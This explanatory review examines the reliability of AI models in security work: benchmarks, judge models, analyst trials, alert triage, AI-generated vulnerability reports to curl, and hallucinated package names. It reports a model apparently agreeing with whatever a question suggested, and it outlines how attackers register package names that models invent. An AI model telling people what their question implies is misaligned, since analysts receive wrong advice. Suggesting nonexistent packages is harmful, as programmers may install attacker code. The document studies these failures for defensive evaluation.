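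DeepSeek answered yes both when asked whether it was safe to turn the machine off immediately and when asked whether it was unsafe. It may have agreed with whatever the question suggested. If so, an officer who worries about the wrong thing would get the wrong advice.

Five published examples can't give an error rate, and they don't separate the effect of wording from ordinary variation between answers. The right answer is also less certain than it seems, because Sleeba C and Nath note that some official advice recommends an immediate shutdown to stop ransomware from spreading, and in one of their questions it is spreading. Their stronger point is that tests count a wrong technique label and an instruction that destroys evidence as one error each, although only the label can be corrected later.

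### When a model marks the answers

Software can compare a CWE number with an answer key, but it can't easily grade a paragraph about an attacker. Measures of shared wording are a poor way to grade one. Chen and colleagues compared two summaries of a campaign by the group Water Gamayun. Analysts preferred the detailed summary, but it scored 0.306 on a common measure of this kind, while the short one scored 0.342.

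The researchers therefore had GPT-4o mark the text about attackers and causes. Experts checked its verdicts on about 100 articles, and the researchers revised the instructions over two rounds until agreement exceeded 95%. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the experts saw GPT-4o's verdicts and explanations first, which made them more likely to agree. Having the experts mark new examples independently would be a better check.

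GPT-4o marked its own text as well as that of other models, so it could have favoured its own writing. There is no sign that it did, since its text about attackers received the lowest marks. GPT-4o may even have marked too harshly, by treating missing detail as inaccuracy. Its text about attackers averaged 1.5 for accuracy, between "factually incorrect" and "significant inaccuracies" on the scale, but a typical expert comment on the models' text was that it was "generally accurate but sparse".

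To count useful pages in the search stage, a model judged whether each page contained anything new compared with the starting article. The published marking instructions don't require the page to be correct or to concern the same incident, so an article about an unrelated attack could count as useful.

Even a good judge distorts low scores. Let s be the true share of right answers, a the chance that the judge accepts a right answer, and b the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Then

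measured score = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Suppose right answers are marked correct with probability a = 0.95 and wrong answers with probability b = 0.05. A model that is right 60% of the time then scores 59%, but one that is right 5% of the time scores 9.5%, nearly twice its true accuracy.

Tests can often avoid most of this. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o to mark ExCyTIn-Bench because some models ignored the required answer format, but the answers are mostly short identifiers. *CT0* (2026), which reran part of the benchmark, found that 567 of the 599 questions in the current public version had answers in a fixed form, and marked its sample by exact comparison. CTI-REALM, which Microsoft released in March 2026, tests whether models can write rules for detecting attacks. According to *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026), 72.5% of the CTI-REALM score needs no judge. The leading model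 in that study, GLM-5.3-flash, received the same score to two decimal places whether or not it was one of its own judges.

Marks on a five-point scale also don't show how many statements in a report are false. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies, more than twenty of which named hallucination as a concern. Only one had measured its rate in a complete system for this kind of work. It reported 4%, under favourable conditions that others can't reproduce.

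### Exam scores and working performance

Palmieri and colleagues contrast GPT-4o's lead over human experts on CyberMetric with its results on CyberThreat-Eval, and conclude that the lead is an artefact of how the exam works. The contrast is real, but it doesn't show that people would do better on the working tasks, because CyberThreat-Eval compares models with labels that experts produced and gives no score for an analyst working alone. Its results are also too mixed for a simple verdict. For example, o3-mini's text about causes averaged 4.6 out of 5 for accuracy.

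An exam can barely separate two models that perform very differently on working tasks. On CyberMetric's 80-question version, GPT-5 got only one more answer right than GPT-4o, but on ExCyTIn-Bench, GPT-5 at high reasoning earned nearly twice GPT-4o's reward. AthenaBench's questions about weakness types also didn't show this difference, while its questions about techniques showed it clearly. Two models are far too few to establish which exams predict performance on working tasks. That would require testing many models on the same exams and the same tasks.

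Deason and colleagues warn against using their scores to predict how a model will perform in a particular organisation, but think the scores can show which of two models reasons better about security. The same models ranked quite differently on the attribution tasks in CTIBench and AthenaBench, so a model that does better on one task may not do better on a related one.

Real work also involves many steps, and errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete an investigation with seven independent steps only 48% of the time. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* found such a gap on easy malware analysis, where GPT-5 had a partial success rate of 91.67% but fully solved only one of two scenarios.

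An analyst needs evidence that a colleague can check. *APTInvestBench* (2026) gave eleven models the records of simulated intrusions. On average, the models found sufficient evidence for 44.3% of the attacker's actions that the records could reveal, but the evidence they formally cited supported only 25.0% of them.

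## Analysts using models, and errors seen in live use

A person who reads a model's wrong answer may catch the error, or may trust the answer and do worse than they would have alone. Only tests with people can show which happens more often. Microsoft has run several such trials, all randomised, most of them on Security Copilot, an assistant it sells to security teams.

### Trials of Security Copilot

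In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Microsoft Copilot for Security*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) had outside participants summarise an incident, analyse a script, write an incident report and work through a response. One group used Copilot and a control group did not. The first trial tested people new to the profession, and the second tested 147 experienced professionals, according to Microsoft's *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment*. Edelman and colleagues report large gains in speed and accuracy.

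Bono and Xu (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, tested people who manage employees' logins and devices. Those with Copilot were 34.53% more accurate and finished in 29.79% less time. In free-response tasks they also found 146.07% more relevant facts, although this count doesn't show how many false ones they included.

Evidence from live operations is weaker. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024) found that organisations that had adopted Copilot resolved incidents 30.13% faster than a control group in the third month, with no significant difference in the first two. The published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of less than 1% to about 51% for the third-month result. The study was not randomised, so the adopters may have been improving anyway.

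According to Microsoft, its Office of the Chief Economist ran the trial with experienced professionals. Bono and Xu also work there. Randomisation stops a company from putting the better analysts in the group given its product, but Microsoft still chose the tasks and the measures. An average gain also doesn't show what people do when the assistant is wrong.

### When the model says "safe"

Antipov (2026) reported in a Russian article from October, *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, that analysts who had been told "safe" by an AI missed three times as many attacks as analysts working without a hint. Bono (2025) published the same figure for Microsoft in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*.

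Bono tested an agent that sorts emails which employees have reported as phishing. Each of 167 outside security analysts judged 25 real emails and earned between $35 and $85, depending on speed and accuracy. Chance decided who worked under which conditions:

- 52 analysts worked without AI.
- 56 saw the agent's verdict and explanation for each email, with the emails it judged malicious first.
- 59 got the emails in the same order but did not know that an agent had sorted them.

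The agent had judged all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so Bono had to create its mistakes. To create a missed attack, Bono changed the verdict to safe and attached an explanation that suited a harmless email of the same kind. Each analyst's queue contained one missed attack and one harmless email wrongly marked malicious.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Analysts wrong, without AI | Analysts wrong, with the verdict |
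|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Malicious (right) | 18% | 12% |
| Harmless | Not malicious (right) | 35% | 14% |
| Harmless | Malicious (wrong) | 48% | 54% |
| Attack | Not malicious (wrong) | 17% | 46% |

The "three times" figure comes from the last row. Each analyst saw only one such email, so the row compares about 26 of 56 people with 9 of 52. The gap is 29 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 17 points, so the effect is very likely real but its size is uncertain.

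This looks like over-reliance, which means accepting a model's answer with too little checking, though the aided analysts had reason to trust the agent. Bono had told them that 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were right, and in their queues 19 of 20 were. The same trust cut their errors on harmless emails from 35% to 14%. The staged mistakes may also exaggerate the problem, because an agent's real misses are probably harder emails, which unaided analysts would miss more often too.

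Analysts were more careful with the opposite verdict. They accepted a wrong "malicious" only slightly more often than the control group made the same mistake, a difference that chance could explain. They also spent 2.8 minutes on each malicious email, compared with 1.9 in the control group. (The paper gives these times in seconds, but they match its totals only as minutes.)

In Bono's main result, the agent let analysts find 6.5 times as many attacks per minute. This assumes that the agent makes no mistakes and closes every email it judges harmless without an analyst seeing it. If the agent's precision and recall are both 80% and a fifth of the emails are malicious, the figure falls to 3.1. In both cases, about 83% of the gain comes from closing emails and the rest from the verdicts and explanations.

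Bono concludes that closing emails this way does not reduce protection. With the 80% agent, analysts found 70% of attacks, compared with 79% for those without AI. After adjustment for experience, the loss was 4 points and not statistically significant, but the p-value implies a margin of error of about 12 points, so the trial can't rule out a substantial loss. If the aided analysts had reviewed the whole queue, the rates in the table suggest they would have found 81% of attacks (0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 54%), because even analysts who trust the agent too much catch about half of the attacks it wrongly clears.

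### What analysts ask during live work

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examines the questions analysts choose to ask, rather than questions set for them in a trial. It covers 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. eSentire and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, funded the work.

In the largest group of queries, 31%, analysts asked about commands, typically "what does this do?" Another 22% were requests for help with wording, for example in an incident description, and 11% concerned code, scripts or search patterns. Attacks and threat intelligence were a smaller category. These analysts therefore didn't mainly need answers to the questions that fill most security benchmarks, such as which CWE type fits a flaw or which group was responsible for an attack. Explaining a command still requires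 considerable knowledge, because the prompt contains the command but not the meaning of its options.

Only about 4% of queries asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used the model to understand evidence and made the decisions themselves. That is plausible, but GPT-4 often pointed out suspicious behaviour unprompted in its explanations, so an analyst could adopt its judgement without asking for it. The set-up also discouraged requests for verdicts, because GPT-4 had no access to the internet or to eSentire's systems, and company rules barred analysts from entering confidential data.

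One analyst sent about 600 queries, but 34 of the 45 analysts used the model little. Thirteen analysts stopped within two months, one of them after two wrong answers in a row, while others continued despite apparent errors. Singh and colleagues did not measure how many answers were right, so growing use shows only that analysts found the model helpful. A follow-up will cover two years of data and include analysts' own accounts, according to CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study*.

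*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an earlier experiment, with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, that looked at errors in a common task, writing summaries. Summaries that a model wrote alone often left out critical details or introduced inaccuracies. When analysts and the model wrote them together, the work took less effort and the summaries were more readable and consistent.

### What security teams report

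Use has grown since then, at least by teams' own accounts. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports a survey by Dropzone AI, which sells AI for security operations. 39% of respondents had AI in full production, and 39% used it for autonomous investigations. Respondents also reported that 55% of alerts are never investigated, and only 2% of organisations said they fully investigate every alert. According to Kelly's headline, "trust is still lacking".

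A February 2026 Vectra AI survey of 1,450 security specialists had similar results. Organisations received nearly 3,000 alerts a day on average and left 63% of them unaddressed. Antipov points out that these numbers come from respondents' answers, not system logs, and that Vectra sells detection tools.

Neither survey's figures are error rates, and a team's trust in a model may not match how often it is right. But the backlog matters for judging a model's mistakes, because without the model, analysts might never look at the alerts it closes.

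### One hundred attacks among 10,000 alerts

Suppose a monitoring system produces 10,000 alerts, of which 100 are real attacks. A model catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless alerts.

| | Model raises | Model closes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless alerts | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The model is right about 95% of the alerts, yet only 95 of the 590 it raises are real, or 16%. Harmless alerts are so common that even a small error rate on them produces many false alarms. In general,

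share of raised alerts that are real = r × c ÷ (r × c + (1 − r) × f)

where r is the share of all alerts that are real attacks, c the share of attacks the model catches, and f the share of harmless alerts it flags.

Test results can look much better than this because attacks make up a larger share of the alerts in tests. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an agent caught 97.1% of 475 attacks and wrongly flagged 85 of 319 false alarms, so 84% of the alerts it flagged were real attacks. With the same error rates on the 10,000 alerts above, it would flag about 2,700, and fewer than 4% of those would be real attacks.

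What the errors cost depends on what the model is allowed to do. Bono's trial gives a rough idea of how analysts would respond to the 95% model's verdicts:

| Arrangement | Alerts that people review | Attacks found | Harmless alerts treated as attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts without a model | 10,000 | 82 | about 3,530 |
| Analysts see a verdict on every alert | 10,000 | 86 | about 1,580 |
| Model closes alerts, analysts review the rest | 590 | 84 | about 270 |
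| Model decides everything | 0 | 95 | 495 |

These are illustrations rather than forecasts, because the rates come from a phishing task in which a fifth of the emails were attacks, and people may be less attentive when only one alert in a hundred is real. The first two arrangements are also unrealistic, since 10,000 reviews would take about 380 hours at the pace of Bono's unaided analysts.

When the model only advises analysts, its false alarms are the main burden. Five of every six alerts it raises are for harmless activity, so analysts lose time on them and may start to dismiss its warnings. Analysts can still review the five attacks it misses, but less carefully than if the model hadn't labeled them safe.

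When the model closes alerts alone, those five attacks matter most, because nobody sees them again. Even if a supervisor checks 100 closed alerts at random, the chance of finding any of the five is about 5%. For a 95% chance, the supervisor would have to check about 4,240 closed alerts, or 45% of the total, which would use up most of the time saved.

Wrongly closing five of the 100 attacks may still be better than leaving many alerts unread. A team that read a random 45% of the alerts would miss 55 of the attacks, even if it judged every alert it read correctly. Real teams choose better than that, but they would have to choose very well to miss only five.

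The 495 false alarms become a serious problem again if the model can also act, for example by cutting a computer off from the network. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) simulated this with 73 attack cases. When a person reviewed every alert, the team contained 32 attacks in a median time of 28.7 minutes. When the model acted on its own if it was at least 80% confident, the median time fell to 8.9 minutes and human reviews fell from 76 a day to 6. But this setup contained only 17 attacks, because the model had closed others as harmless. Two of the model's 16 actions a day hit harmless activity, such as an engineer working during an incident.

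A threshold of 95% gave 14 actions a day, 1.3 of them wrong. The error rate fell only from about 12% to 9%, as expected when a model's confidence poorly predicts its errors.

Requiring evidence before the model may close an alert seems more promising. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), models often dismissed attacks when they had retrieved no records. The study tested a stricter system, AIDA, and five other approaches on the same 1,247 alerts. In 225 investigations of real attacks, each of the five got at least one empty search result in 97 to 208 cases, while AIDA did in ten. AIDA also passed on to analysts 23 of the 26 attacks that all five had missed. Antipov likewise argues that if a network log never arrived, its absence doesn't prove that nothing happened.

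Microsoft's Triage Agent takes on about 80% of the alerts from the company's Defender software, according to Antipov (2026) in *Один ИИ взламывает, второй расследует, третий чинит*, though it may not close every alert it takes on.

### False vulnerability reports

Some errors affect people who never used the model. curl is a free program for transferring data over networks, with perhaps thirty billion installations. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has documented how AI has changed the security reports that strangers send to the project, most recently in *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026).

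From 2019, curl paid over $100,000 in rewards for vulnerability reports, which led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. For years more than 15% of the reports were correct, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. Many of the 2025 reports were what Stenberg calls "AI slop", text that a model had produced and the sender had not checked.

Stenberg tried several remedies, according to LWN, a news site for the Linux community. A form that asked senders to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports, until people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts the next day, and public shaming helped only a little. Curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

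Besides models, Stenberg blames people who exaggerate their findings in the hope of a reward. Other open-source projects, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, had no comparable rise in reports to their programmes, so curl's figures don't show how common the problem was elsewhere.

Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that by spring slop was no longer a problem, although almost every report now involved AI. In *The pressure*, Stenberg describes the quality of the reports as "way higher than ever before". Better models probably explain much of this, but the reward had ended only weeks earlier, which also removed a reason to send false reports, so the two effects are hard to separate.

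The errors that remain are of another kind. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, went through 45 findings from an AI scan of curl's code:

| Verdict of the curl team | Findings |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug without security consequences | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 findings, 41 described a real fault, but most of those exaggerated its importance, much as the models in CTIBench overestimated severity. The one completely wrong finding was potentially the most harmful, because it recommended replacing correct code with code that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

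The vulnerability reports sent to curl improved, but checking them took no less work. By May 2026, the project was receiving more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025, and a detailed report takes longer to check than obvious nonsense. The project stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July, as Stenberg (2026) had announced in *curl summer of bliss*. Many of the reports were correct, however. Later in the year, Stenberg (2026) counted 81 vulnerabilities confirmed so far in 2026, nearly as many as the reward programme had found in almost seven years.

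### Package names that attackers can register

Programmers usually install ready-made packages of code from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A model writing code may name a package that doesn't exist. Trying to install it usually fails, but anyone can upload to these registries, so an attacker can collect the names that models invent and register malicious code under them in advance. A programmer who follows the model's suggestion would then install the attacker's code, which was the danger with the nonexistent dotenv-vault-lite. *Slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (Nesbitt, 2025) traces the name of this attack, "slopsquatting", to a conversation in April 2025.

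Looking up an invented CVE number exposes it, but looking up an invented package name no longer does once an attacker has registered it.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) measured how often models name software packages that do not exist. Sixteen models wrote 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code in response to questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow and prompts that a model had written from descriptions of popular packages. On average, the share of named packages that did not exist was at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open models. Together, the models invented 205,474 different names.

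Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the test in April 2026 with five newer models and the same prompts:

| Model | Invented share of packages named | Answers with at least one invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

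DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, now does as well as the commercial models, but those have barely improved since 2024. GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest rate per answer partly because it returned no usable code for 31.51% of the prompts. None of the models could search a registry, and giving them access to one might prevent many of these errors.

Small open models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models in four languages, and the smallest DeepSeek model invented 39.2% of the packages it named. Larger models from the same families had rates 16 to 21 percentage points lower, but all of them still invented some packages.

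Churilov at first counted some correct code as wrong because the name Python code uses for a package can differ from its name in the registry. Correcting this and checking every name against the live registries lowered Churilov's rates by about a fifth.

The package names most useful to an attacker are those that several models invent. All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of four companies' products. Some names can't be registered, though, because four of the 104 are in a section of npm reserved for one organisation, and PyPI blocks some names.

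Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or 1.1%. At least one of the 25 packages contained malware. It is unclear how many of the others attackers registered, because Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of them, and researchers and defenders also register names to keep attackers out. Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public during those six months, but the names on it were no more likely to be registered than the rest. With so few registrations, the comparison could have detected only a large effect.

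The models also suggested at least 23 names of malware packages that the registries have removed. Thirteen of the names are on npm, which now holds them itself, so an attacker can't simply take them over.

Such harm is therefore clearly possible, and researchers have shown that people do download a package published under an invented name. How many programmers have been harmed is unknown, because neither Spracklen and colleagues nor Churilov counted those who installed malware on a model's advice.
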